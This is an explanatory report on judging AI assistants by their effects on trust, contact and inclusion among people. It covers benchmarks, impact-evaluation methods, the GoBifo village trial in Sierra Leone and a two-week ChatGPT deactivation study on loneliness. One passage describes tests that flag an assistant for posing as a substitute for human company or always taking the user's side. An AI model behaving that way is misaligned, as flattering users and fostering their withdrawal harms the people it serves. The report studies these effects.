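# Judging AI assistants by their effects on relationships and communities

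## What relational outcomes are and how AI assistants are judged today

AI assistants are general-purpose conversational systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that people use mostly for information, writing and practical tasks. Developers test them before release, and outside researchers test them afterwards. Most of these tests measure what a system can do or how often it produces something harmful. A smaller body of research examines what happens between people once an assistant is in use among them, including whether they still turn to one another for help, make up after quarrels, trust strangers, and let less powerful members of a group have a say. Its methods come largely from economics, public health and psychology.

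For example, a payroll clerk in the second week of a new job might not know how to enter back pay for someone returning from parental leave. A few years ago, the clerk would have asked the colleague at the next desk. Now the clerk asks an AI assistant instead and gets a correct answer within seconds.

### What the existing tests record

A capability benchmark is a standard test of what a model can do, scored on its outputs. It would mark the answer to the clerk's question as correct. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the shared test tasks of the 1980s and explains that if the test conditions stay constant, a difference between two systems' scores must come from the systems. Developers publish these scores in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos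 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes capability results for software engineering, mathematics, legal work, healthcare and much else.

A harm benchmark is a standard test of how often a model produces or assists with something judged harmful. The clerk's exchange would not count as a failure on such a test. In its main harm benchmark, Anthropic sends the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and reports the "harmless response rate", the share of replies that did not help with the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% with no added instructions and 99.53% on the company's consumer site. A companion test measures how often the model wrongly refuses requests that only sound dangerous, and the rates in the same two settings were 0% and 0.34%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar measure, the safe completion rate. OpenAI computes it on conversations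 chosen because earlier models handled them badly, so the scores do not show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Neither kind of test would record that the clerk didn't ask the colleague, or show whether that mattered. When a newcomer asks a colleague for help, the colleague often notices that the newcomer is finding the job hard, the newcomer learns who knows what, and the colleague may feel freer to ask for something in return next time. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers' related concern that people who look up dates and shared stories with a chatbot, instead of piecing them together in conversation, may change how a group keeps its memories. Nobody has shown that this happens. The missed conversation may also have been no loss, if the colleague was busy and the clerk would have been embarrassed to ask.

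In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) observed that even safety evaluation consisted mainly of capability tests. They proposed two further layers, one for how people interact with a system and one for its effects on society. Burden and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 125 evaluation papers by approach and classed 72 (57%) as benchmarking, 13 (10%) as safety testing and 4 (3.2%) as measuring real-world impact. They chose the papers for variety, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the field. The few real-world studies mostly tested whether people did a task better with AI than without it.

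*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of social impact testing, also leaves out relational outcomes. It examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, and scored each from 0 to 3 for detail on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost and the labour of moderators and data workers. It excluded trust and other effects on people and society because they depend on where and how someone deploys the model. That boundary is sensible for a study of models in isolation, but it means that an effect on trust can go unexamined at release because nobody has deployed the model yet. Commercial motives also weigh heavily in what developers choose to test. One company interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often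 run only if they help adoption, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator.

### Relations among people as an outcome

A relational outcome is a state of affairs between people that deploying an AI assistant may change, such as trust, contact, support, inclusion or the quality of discussion. It is easily confused with two related ideas.

A user's own well-being, which includes mood, stress and satisfaction with life, is different from a relational outcome. A clerk may feel calmer with an assistant available, but this doesn't show whether the clerk's relationship with a colleague has changed. Loneliness is harder to classify because it is one person's feeling about their ties to others, so a careful study of loneliness also counts actual contact.

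The other kind of relational outcome is the user's relationship with the AI. People grow attached to companion chatbots, which they use mainly for company and emotional support, and sometimes to ordinary assistants. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for this bond, gives models a set of prompts and classifies their replies by whether they reinforce companionship or keep a boundary. A strong bond with a chatbot might crowd out friendships or coexist with them harmlessly. The benchmark doesn't measure which happens, because it includes no information about the user's friends.

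Relational outcomes are changes in relations among people, and they can move in a different direction from the other two kinds of outcome. Denton and colleagues compare the near-term benefits of AI use with its possible long-term harms. For social health, the benefits include relief from loneliness and practice at social skills, and the harms include withdrawal from others and less patience with the friction of human company. They also separate effects on the individual from effects on the social fabric, meaning the ties, trust, norms and habits of mutual help that connect the members of a community. A user losing patience with friends is an individual effect, but if people in a neighbourhood stop expecting favours to be returned, the social fabric has changed, even for residents who have never used a chatbot. Much of this is conjecture gathered from other work. They also report that rehearsing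 a hard conversation with an AI can give someone the confidence to have it.

Their explanation of why developers miss such effects is more solid. Developers train assistants partly on people's preferences between replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters can judge immediately whether a reply feels helpful, but not whether a year of such replies has left the user with fewer friends.

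Some recent tests come close to measuring relational outcomes. For users it knows or believes to be under 18, OpenAI trains its model not to present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships, and it tests how the model handles "emotional reliance". *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a second model to find conversations in which the user shows signs of loneliness, dependence on the AI or conflict with family and friends. This judge flags the assistant for posing as a replacement for human company, approving of withdrawal or always taking the user's side, unless the user had asked for a companion. These checks are worthwhile, but a model could pass them all while its users drifted apart, because they score the assistant's replies and don't measure what happens afterwards, such as whether a teenager rings a friend.

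Sociologists have older names for what might be gained or lost. Social capital means the connections among people and the norms of reciprocity and trustworthiness that those connections produce. The school reformer L. J. Hanifan used the phrase in a 1916 article on local support for rural schools to mean the goodwill, fellowship and sympathy among a community's families. The political scientist Robert Putnam later popularized the term, along with the distinction between bonding ties, which hold similar people together, and bridging ties, which run across groups. Social cohesion is how well a whole community or society holds together. A town of two close-knit halves that never speak to each other has many bonding ties but little cohesion. More ties are not always better. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used social capital to explain how wealthy families pass advantages to their own kind, which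 would count as a success in a study that measured only the number of connections.

Scholars have written a lot about AI and social cohesion but have done little to measure it. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, 768 of them on well-being. Social cohesion had recently become the most common well-being topic, defined broadly to include misinformation, surveillance and concentrated power as well as trust and community bonds. Of the studies on social cohesion, 64% were conceptual, and 51% took a mainly negative view. The main database searches covered publications only through 2024, so the review will have missed most of the recent trials. The negative expectations in conceptual papers are hypotheses that need empirical studies to test them.

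### How to find out what an assistant changed

An impact evaluation studies what changed because of an intervention, compared with what would have happened without it. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, explains how to do this for AI. It accompanies the Magenta Book, the Treasury's handbook on evaluation. The guidance does not cover benchmark testing. It describes such testing as crucial for showing that a system is effective and safe, but says that impact evaluation needs "a distinct approach and broader sources of evidence".

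They start with a theory of change, a written chain of steps from what an organization puts in to what it hopes to achieve, with the mechanism, assumptions and risks at each step. At the clerk's payroll firm, the chain might be that the firm buys licences, clerks put routine questions to the assistant, senior staff are interrupted less, and payroll closes a day sooner. They warn that a chain listing only intended results will probably miss the unintended ones. One remedy they suggest is a "pre-mortem", a meeting where everyone assumes the project has failed and proposes reasons why. Someone at the firm might suggest that the newcomers never got to know anyone.

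Their hypothetical chatbot example shows how easily an evaluation can miss a relational outcome. A department puts a chatbot based on a language model on its website, and the evaluators choose two primary outcomes: user satisfaction and the number of calls to the call centre. Fewer calls count as a success, and they do help the department's budget. But a missing call might be a loss for someone who lives alone, or for someone whose second problem the person answering would have noticed, and neither outcome would show it.

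Suppose the payroll firm counts how often clerks ask each other for help and finds that the number falls after the assistant arrives. The drop alone is weak evidence that the assistant caused it, because new clerks ask fewer questions every month as they learn the job. The firm needs to compare the result with the counterfactual, which is what the same clerks would have done over the same months without the assistant. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. Every method of impact evaluation is a way of dealing with this problem, and the guidance sorts the methods into three families.

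**Experimental methods** randomly assign people to the groups being compared. If a lottery decides which clerks get the assistant, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the assistant. The lottery can also decide who gets access first, or who receives training and encouragement to use the assistant. Encouragement is the practical choice where everyone can already open ChatGPT on a phone.

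Relational outcomes are hard to study by assigning individuals at random, because giving one person an assistant can also affect the people they deal with. If a clerk with the assistant stops asking questions of a colleague without it, the colleague has fewer conversations too. This spillover, an effect on someone who did not receive the intervention, shrinks the difference between the groups even though the office as a whole is talking less. The usual solution is to randomize whole offices. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the more general advice to randomize at the level at which people affect one another. It also covers the related problem of comparison group members who secretly use AI.

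**Quasi-experimental methods** compare groups that were not randomly assigned. Suppose the firm's northern office gets the assistant in March and the southern office does not. Weekly questions to colleagues fall from 20 to 14 per clerk in the north and from 19 to 17 in the south. The estimated effect is (14 − 20) − (17 − 19) = −4 questions a week. This method, called difference-in-differences, is valid only if the two offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the north also lost its friendliest manager in March, the estimate is wrong. Other designs compare people just above and just below a cut-off for access, or match each user with a similar non-user.

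Evaluators use **theory-based methods** to explain how, for whom and in what setting a change came about, without putting an exact number on it. In contribution analysis, they gather several kinds of evidence on each link of the theory of change and judge how credible it is that the intervention helped. The chatbot example uses this approach because the department had also overhauled its website two months earlier. Satisfaction rose more steeply after the chatbot than after the overhaul, so the evaluators concluded that the chatbot contributed more. That conclusion is reasonable, but a slow response to the new website would produce much the same pattern. In outcome harvesting, evaluators first collect whatever changes they can find and then work backwards to the causes, which suits relational effects that nobody listed in advance.

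Whatever the method, an average can hide differences between groups. The firm might find that conversations per clerk had not changed overall, while newcomers had half as many as before and experienced clerks had more. Evaluating inclusion is mostly a matter of comparing groups in this way. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* says that differences between groups are likely to be unusually large with AI, because of skewed training data, systems that pursue their objective in unintended ways, and tools that some people with disabilities find hard to use. It recommends that evaluators plan for enough people in each group that matters, recruit extra members of small groups, and correct for the extra recruitment in the analysis.

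Researchers who measure many outcomes can also mistake chance results for real effects. If the assistant changes nothing and they test twelve unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publish their hypotheses, main outcomes and planned analysis before they see the data, so that readers can tell a predicted result from a chance one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would cut the risk in this example to about 6%.

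To compare results from different scales, researchers state effects in standard deviations (SD). They divide the change by the usual spread of scores between people. For example, if a loneliness questionnaire has a spread of 10 points, and people with an assistant average 44 while people without one average 46, the effect is (44 − 46) / 10 = −0.2 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an assistant would be less lonely than about 58% of people without one. That shift is modest for one person but may be important across a country.

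These calculations don't help if the questionnaire measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. Support between colleagues is hard to observe, so the firm might instead count messages on the office chat as a proxy, or stand-in measure. But messages also increase when instructions are confusing, and the count may miss the most helpful conversations because they happened in person. Another hypothetical case in the UK guidance has the same weakness. The evaluators want to know whether an AI system leads officials to reject valid grant applications. They can't observe this directly, so they count successful appeals, which leaves out applicants who were wrongly refused and never appealed. Relational outcomes nearly always require a proxy, and much of the disagreement over any one result is about whether the proxy is valid.

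The first of the nine cases ahead is about inclusion in a village aid programme in Sierra Leone. The next four cover loneliness and everyday contact during two weeks without AI assistants, the effects of giving people a chatbot to talk to, willingness to make up after a quarrel, and trust between strangers when ChatGPT makes the decisions. Three more cover help-seeking on Stack Overflow, on Reddit and among colleagues; the quality of discussion with an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine; and partisan hostility among people whose social media feeds researchers re-ranked. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the last case, scores how models behave in simulated conversations.

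## Measuring inclusion in Sierra Leone: a village aid programme put to trial

Inclusion is the degree to which members with little power take part in a group's discussions, decisions and benefits. *Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, 2012) describes an unusually thorough attempt to measure it in rural Sierra Leone. The study tested whether an aid programme that required villages to include women and young people in decisions changed how the villages ran their affairs. It did not involve AI, but its methods would suit any organization that wants to know whether a new tool has changed who gets a say.

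### What the programme asked of villages

Sierra Leone's eleven-year civil war ended in 2002. Scholars blame the war partly on the power of elites in the capital and the countryside. Rural chiefs come from hereditary ruling houses, serve for life and control much of the land and labour. Women cannot become chiefs in much of the country, and young men also have little say. A 2005 survey found that, among people who had attended a community meeting, 59% of men and 29% of women had spoken at one.

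The government's GoBifo programme (the name means "move forward" in Krio, the country's common language) began work in villages in 2006 with World Bank funding. Each village received grants worth $4,667, about $100 per household, for projects such as latrines, school repairs, livestock and carpentry training. In return, the village had to set up a development committee that included women and "youths", meaning adults under 35. One of the three signatories on the village bank account had to be a woman, and GoBifo released further money only if there was evidence that these groups were taking part. According to J-PAL, the research centre that helped run the evaluation, separate groups of villagers drew up their own plans and then merged them into one. Facilitators visited each village about one day a week. The programme spent roughly as much on training, facilitation and oversight as it did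 on grants.

The designers hoped that people would learn by doing. A woman who had managed a budget and spoken in GoBifo meetings might speak up in other meetings too, and her neighbours might get used to hearing her. The designers also hoped that a village with a committee and a bank account would find its next project easier to organize. Economists use the term collective action for people pooling money, labour or effort for something that benefits all of them.

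GoBifo's staff counted how many women and youths attended and spoke at programme meetings. Those counts could show that villages were following the programme's rules, but not whether any change would last once the rules and money were gone. Casey and colleagues therefore looked mainly at decisions made outside the programme.

### Assigning whole villages by lottery

A computer picked 118 villages to receive GoBifo and 118 as a comparison group. It drew them separately within each ward, a local government area of about 10,000 people, so both groups had the same number of villages from every ward. Before the programme started, the researchers compared the groups on 96 measures and found noticeable differences on seven, about what chance would produce. Every village in the programme group took part, and no comparison village did.

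The lottery assigned whole villages because neighbours share a chief, a general meeting and latrines, which makes spillovers within a village unavoidable. The villages were far enough apart that Casey and colleagues thought spillovers between them were unlikely.

Randomizing whole communities makes a trial much larger. Suppose evaluators want to detect an effect of 0.10 SD at the 5% threshold with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding the effect if it is real. If they could assign people one by one, each arm of the trial (the programme group or the comparison group) would need

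2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² = 1,568 people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 2 is there because chance affects the average in both arms. The effect is squared, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

That calculation treats each person as a separate piece of evidence. But neighbours share a chief, a school and a harvest, and they tend to give similar answers, so a second interview in the same village adds less than an interview somewhere else. The within-village correlation expresses this similarity on a scale where 0 means that neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 means that they are identical. With 20 people per village and a correlation of 0.05, the sample has to grow by a factor of

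1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95.

Each arm now needs about 3,060 people, or 153 villages. Interviewing more people in each village is a poor substitute for adding villages. With 100 interviews per village, each arm would still need 94 villages and about 9,330 people, and it would need at least 79 villages however many people were interviewed in each. Evaluators who give an AI assistant to whole offices or schools have the same problem.

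The GoBifo trial had 12 households per village. If the correlation was again 0.05, it had 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.13 SD on a single survey question. A village meeting gives only one observation per village, however many people attend, so the detectable effect for outcomes measured at meetings rises to about 0.36 SD. Casey and colleagues recovered much of the lost precision by combining many outcomes.

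### Deciding in advance what would count

There is no standard measure of how inclusive a village is, and the researchers ended up with 334 outcomes. To limit their own freedom to choose among them, they agreed on a list of hypotheses with GoBifo's managers in October 2005, before the lottery. The list also prevented the managers from saying, if the trial found no effect on one outcome, that they had been aiming at another. The managers were interested in "social capital", but the researchers considered it too vague and worried that someone would later accuse them of measuring the wrong parts of it.

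In August 2009 the researchers archived a detailed plan that placed each outcome under a hypothesis, and in 2010 they added a supplement for a later round of visits. The plan was an imperfect safeguard because staff were already entering the 2009 survey data when it was archived, though nobody had begun the analysis. While writing the article, the researchers also regrouped some outcomes into a twelfth hypothesis, on whether the programme had done what it promised. They then sorted the hypotheses into two families, with three on projects, infrastructure and economic welfare, and nine on institutions, including inclusion, collective action and trust. They report all of these changes in the article.

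The researchers built an index for each hypothesis. They coded every outcome so that higher meant better, converted it to standard deviation (SD) units and took a plain average. This gave them one test of inclusion instead of 47. They then corrected for having tested twelve hypotheses. The index for participation in local governance rose by 0.09 SD, with a p-value of 0.045, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 4.5% of the time. That result passes the 5% threshold on its own, but the correction raised the p-value to 0.315.

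Averaging outcomes into an index can also hide a real change. If GoBifo had doubled the number of women who spoke and changed nothing else, the index would barely have moved, so it helps that Casey and colleagues also published the result for each outcome separately.

### Watching villages decide

The researchers measured many of the outcomes with ordinary surveys. They measured the most original ones with three staged tasks, which they introduced in May 2009, as GoBifo was nearing its end, and followed up with an unannounced visit five months later.

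The vouchers tested collective action. Each village received six vouchers for a building materials store. A voucher was worth about $17, but only if the village added $33 of its own, so a village that used all six would have $300 to spend. Because villagers could have resold the materials at a profit, any village that could organize a collection had a reason to. Clerks at the store recorded which villages came.

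**The gift meeting** tested inclusion. It went as follows:

1. The day before, the field team asked the village head to call the whole community together.
2. At the meeting, the team offered the village a choice of two gifts worth about $40 each, a carton of batteries or many small bags of iodized salt. Pilot tests had shown that people liked the two about equally and that this led to more discussion.
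3. The team told the villagers that the decision was theirs and withdrew outside the circle.
4. Four observers took notes without commenting. One followed the women, one the youths and one the adults as a whole, while the fourth kept track of each person who spoke.

Under the analysis plan, which Glennerster and Miguel reproduce in their *Supplementary Web Appendix* (2011), observers had to record how long the discussion lasted, whether the village voted, whether a small group left to confer in private, whether the authorities invited women to speak, and who announced the decision. They also rated how much influence women and youths seemed to have.

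To test who benefits, the team gave each village a tarpaulin, a large plastic sheet useful for drying grain or patching a roof, and checked five months later who had used it and for what.

In a trial like this one, observing meetings has a clear advantage over asking villagers about them, because a count of the women who speak means the same thing in both groups of villages. After three years of hearing that women should speak in meetings, villagers in the programme know which answer an interviewer would like. The bias could also run the other way. Glennerster and Miguel anticipated in their plan that GoBifo might make people more alert to unfairness, and so more inclined to complain about a meeting that was no worse than before. Survey questions about trust are open to similar doubts.

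Observation has its own weaknesses. Villagers may behave better with strangers present, and one meeting about a $40 gift may not resemble a dispute over land. Counting speakers also can't show whether anyone listened, which is also a problem for studies of equal voice in AI-mediated discussion. The observers' ratings of influence address this, but they depend on judgement. As a check, the researchers compared the gift meetings with the 2005 survey, taken four years earlier. Villages where more women had reported attending meetings in the survey also had more women at the gift meeting. The correlation for speaking was also positive, but too weak to rule out chance.

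The tarpaulin task was the least informative. Of the comparison villages, 98% held a meeting about the tarpaulin, which left almost no room for improvement. In both groups, nearly every village that used it did so for a public purpose. The researchers suspect that handing it over in front of everyone made it hard for a chief to keep.

### Better latrines, the same meetings

GoBifo delivered the material improvements it had promised. The index for projects, infrastructure and economic welfare rose by 0.298 standard deviations. In the comparison group, 46% of villages had a working latrine, and the share was 21 percentage points higher in the programme group. Programme villages also had more midwife posts and community centres and about 30% more petty traders, and their households had more possessions. Little money seems to have gone missing, since villagers confirmed 86.5% of the 273 payments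 the researchers checked with them.

The index for institutions rose by 0.028 SD, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for inclusion was 0.002 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.07. This interval is narrow enough to rule out all but very small average changes in inclusion.

In the staged tasks, 62 programme villages and 64 comparison villages redeemed vouchers. About 25 women came to a typical gift meeting, and two of them spoke. Programme villages had on average 0.2 fewer women speakers than comparison villages, a difference easily explained by chance, and the data rule out a gain of more than about one extra woman speaking for every four villages. Meetings varied widely. In two villages the chief chose in under a minute without consulting anyone, while in another an open discussion ran for nearly an hour and ended in a formal vote. The programme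 had no detectable effect on which kind of meeting a village held.

Casey and colleagues suggest that established leaders took charge of the new bodies. Women gained some ground, serving as treasurer on 57% of the committees, compared with 31% of those in comparison villages. But in both groups, men chaired about 88% of the committees, and about half the chairs were traditional authorities or elders. The researchers contrast this with India, where reserved seats on village councils gave women formal power over real budgets, and other studies found changes in spending and attitudes. The comparison is suggestive, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

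The trial also tested GoBifo's grants and participation rules together. The rules may have helped the latrines get built, even if they had no effect on later meetings. Finding out would have required a third group of villages that received grants without the rules. GoBifo responded to the findings by putting more weight on participation. 3ie's *Improving the effectiveness of community-driven development in Sierra Leone* (2019), a summary by one of the trial's funders, reports that the findings informed a revised operations manual that focuses on women, youths and closer monitoring of who takes part.

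### Two false stories from the same data

With 334 outcomes and a 5% threshold, chance alone would make about 17 look significant. To show what a researcher could do with such results, Casey and colleagues picked two sets of outcomes from their own data and wrote a plausible story around each.

In the pessimistic story, years of compulsory meetings had worn people out. Residents of programme villages were 11 percentage points less likely to say that everyone had an equal say over the tarpaulin, and 4 points less likely to have voted in the last local election. Their villages were also 12 points less likely to be able to produce the tarpaulin for inspection. In the optimistic story, democratic habits had spread. Programme villages were 14 points more likely to have taken minutes at their latest meeting, and their residents were 6 points more likely to belong to a women's group and more likely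 to agree that young people can be good leaders.

All these differences are in the data, and most would pass a conventional significance test. The researchers could have published an article on either set, and readers could not have known what they had left out. But of the 82 outcomes on the full inclusion list, counting those that applied only to some villages, seven were significant at the 5% level, when chance would produce about four. Four of the seven favoured GoBifo and three went against it.

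A separate World Bank evaluation of GoBifo had no registered plan and found more positive effects. *A pre-analysis plan example*, a BITSS teaching page on research transparency, says it is hard to tell whether selective reporting explains the difference.

### Eleven years after the launch

Some critics objected that village institutions change too slowly for a four-year study. In *The GoBifo project evaluation report* (2013), Casey, Glennerster and Miguel doubted that norms would shift more in the years after the facilitators left than while they were there. Casey, Glennerster and colleagues tested this by returning to all 236 villages in 2016, and reported the results in *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (2023).

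| Effect of GoBifo, in SD | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects, infrastructure and economic welfare | 0.298 | 0.204 |
| Institutions, all outcomes | 0.028 | 0.066 |
| Inclusion | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| Collective action | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Trust | 0.042 | 0.107 |
| Groups and networks | 0.028 | 0.149 |

About two-thirds of the material gain had lasted. The effect on institutions was now statistically significant, though Casey and colleagues thought it too small to matter much in practice. Inclusion still showed no detectable change.

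The two rounds did not measure the same things, so the table is not good evidence of slow growth in the effect on institutions. The 2016 budget did not cover household surveys, so the team relied on group discussions with local leaders and on its own inspections. On the questions that both rounds asked in the same way, Casey and colleagues found an effect on institutions of 0.086 SD in 2009 and 0.065 SD in 2016, which gives no sign of growth. The lack of household surveys is a serious loss for measuring inclusion, because ordinary women and young people no longer answered for themselves. GoBifo also continued on a smaller scale after 2009 and gave further grants to 60 of its villages, so the 2016 figures reflect more than the original programme.

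The team again watched villages make a decision. District councils were offering 20 grants of $2,500 for local projects, and each village had to nominate five people to lead its application. Observers noted who took part. Across 11 measures of what happened, the effect was 0.009 standard deviations. The margin of error included both no effect and the small gain in the wider index.

In the meantime, the 2014 Ebola epidemic had tested the villages more severely. People in programme villages knew no more about the disease than people in other villages. Programme villages were slightly more likely to have passed by-laws against it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

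Before analysing the 2016 data, the researchers asked 126 people, including officials, aid specialists, academics and students, to predict the results. Policymakers in Sierra Leone expected institutions to have improved by about 0.25 SD, nearly four times the actual figure, while 11 of the 23 academics predicted exactly zero. Everyone was wrong about the grants competition. On average, they predicted that 36% of comparison villages would enter, but 98% did.

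## Two weeks without AI assistants: loneliness and everyday contact

GoBifo's evaluators could compare villages that had the programme with villages that had never had it. A similar study of AI assistants would need people who have never used one, and they are getting hard to find. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one, then compared the two groups' loneliness and social interaction.

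Most of the participants used AI for practical tasks rather than company, much like the payroll clerk who asks an assistant about back pay. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.7% of them. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, Dolan (2026) reports for the news site PsyPost that relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of their past chats.

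### Saved time or missed conversations

An assistant that handles practical chores could affect someone's social life in two opposite ways. According to the time-saving hypothesis, a person who finishes a report an hour early can spend that hour with friends, so taking the assistant away should leave less time for company. According to the displacement hypothesis, people ask the assistant questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague or relative, so taking it away should bring back some of those conversations. Both effects may occur at once, and an experiment that measures the total change can only show which is larger.

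An assistant displaces human help only when people choose it over help they could have had from a person. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*. Ten heavy users in South Korea, mostly students, kept a diary while going without language models for four working days. They had come to see asking a person as an imposition. One feared being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions that are easy to look up. Another preferred to switch from ChatGPT to a rival model, Grok, for a second opinion. Some did turn to people during the study, and two found the help better than what they got from a model. With ten volunteers and no comparison group, the study can't show how common any of this is.

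### Why both groups took a break

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To qualify, a person had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly with Chrome, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers sorted participants into categories by how heavily and how long they had used ChatGPT, then randomized within each category. This put 306 people in the fourteen-day group and 319 in the one-day group.

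The comparison group's one-day break follows a design from research on social media, though letting the group carry on as usual would have been simpler. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment in which people who left Facebook for four weeks spent more time with family and friends, and also more time watching television alone. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much larger trial that paid some users to stay away for six weeks and the others to stay away for only the first week.

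Giving the comparison group a short break reduces two problems. One is demand effects, where people change their answers because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find. If only one group gives something up, its members can easily guess that the study is about the benefits of doing without. The other is unequal dropout. If only one group has to install a blocker, people who dislike doing so will drop out of that group but not the other, and the two groups will no longer be alike.

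However, including a one-day group does little to hide the hypothesis from participants. Someone who has gone ten days without ChatGPT and keeps answering questions about loneliness and socializing may well guess it. They also have a sacrifice to justify, unlike people in the one-day group.

To enforce the break, the researchers had participants install a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI services and checked the recent conversations listed in their ChatGPT accounts. The list covers every device, so messaging ChatGPT from a phone also counted as a violation. The researchers would learn that a participant had used a different assistant on a phone only if the participant admitted it. Participants who completed the fourteen-day break earned an $80 bonus, and those who completed the one-day break earned $5.71.

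### Measuring loneliness and contact

*Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* explains that one widely used scale is based on a definition of loneliness as the unpleasant experience of having relationships that fall short in number or quality. This is different from being alone, since someone with a busy social life may be lonely and someone with two close friends may not be.

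That scale is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and Zhao and colleagues used the version that the psychologist Daniel Russell published in 1996. SPARQtools' *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* reproduces the full version's 20 questions. Each begins "How often do you feel", and the endings include "left out", "part of a group of friends", "that people are around you but not with you" and "that there are people you can turn to". Respondents answer from 1 (never) to 4 (always). Researchers reverse the scores on the positive questions so that a higher score always means more loneliness. No question contains the word "lonely", which helps with people who would be embarrassed to call themselves lonely. Surveys with limited space often use only three of the questions, on lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated.

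In *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996), Russell tested the scale on students, nurses, teachers and elderly people. Answers to the questions agreed closely, with a coefficient alpha between 0.89 and 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores taken a year apart correlated at 0.73, so loneliness is a fairly stable trait and two weeks is a short time to change it. The questions don't specify a period, so a participant halfway through the break might answer about the past week or about life in general. Answers about life in general would hide some of the effect.

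The researchers surveyed all participants before the break, four times between its start and its end, and once more two weeks later. They also sent eleven daily questionnaires (a method called experience sampling) about mood, how many people participants had interacted with, and how much time they had spent socializing and working. People remember one day better than two weeks, so daily reports should be more accurate than a single question at the end. The researchers measured social support with a short form of the Lubben Social Network Scale, which counts the relatives and friends a person is in touch with, can confide in, and could call on for help.

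### What changed

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break, in SD | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the break | −0.10 (p = 0.03) | Primary |
| Emotional state | No significant change | Primary |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 | Secondary |
| Social support | +0.10 | Secondary |
| Time spent working | No significant change | Secondary |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 (p = 0.02) | Follow-up |

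People who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, than people who gave it up for a day. They also saw more of others and reported spending more time socializing. If scores on the full 20-question loneliness scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference is one point, equivalent to each person changing one answer by one step, such as from "sometimes" to "rarely". If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the two-week group was less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group.

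The effect is still somewhat larger than those in the 2025 social media trial, where leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The comparison is loose because the outcomes differ. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in emotional state, the outcome closest to that index. People felt more connected but not noticeably happier, so a study that measured only mood would have missed the change.

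Two weeks after the break, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered. But the fourteen-day group was also still using AI less than before the break, so the lower loneliness may reflect continued light use. The result doesn't show that a two-week break has lasting benefits for someone who then returns to heavy use. There is also no good evidence that the effect grew. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 during the break and −0.30 to −0.03 at the follow-up, and almost all of the first interval lies within the second.

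Loneliness also fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. If this difference is real, it would suggest that displacement increases the longer people use it, but differences between subgroups are often unreliable in a study of this size.

### Where the extra company came from

The group that went fourteen days without assistants socialized more, which is evidence against time-saving being the stronger of the two effects. If assistants had mainly been freeing people to see their friends, the group should have socialized less. Some people may still have lost free time and seen their friends less, as long as others gained more contact than those people lost.

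The unchanged working hours are harder to interpret. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* points out that the experiment did not establish whether people got as much done, or did it as well. The assistants may therefore have been saving time even though working hours stayed the same without them. Some of the South Korean diarists worked overtime or rearranged their schedules. Others dropped tasks or left them until they could use a model again, and one told Oh and colleagues, "I've been putting things off." If the American participants also postponed work, that may be part of why they had more time for company, but they couldn't keep postponing it for a year.

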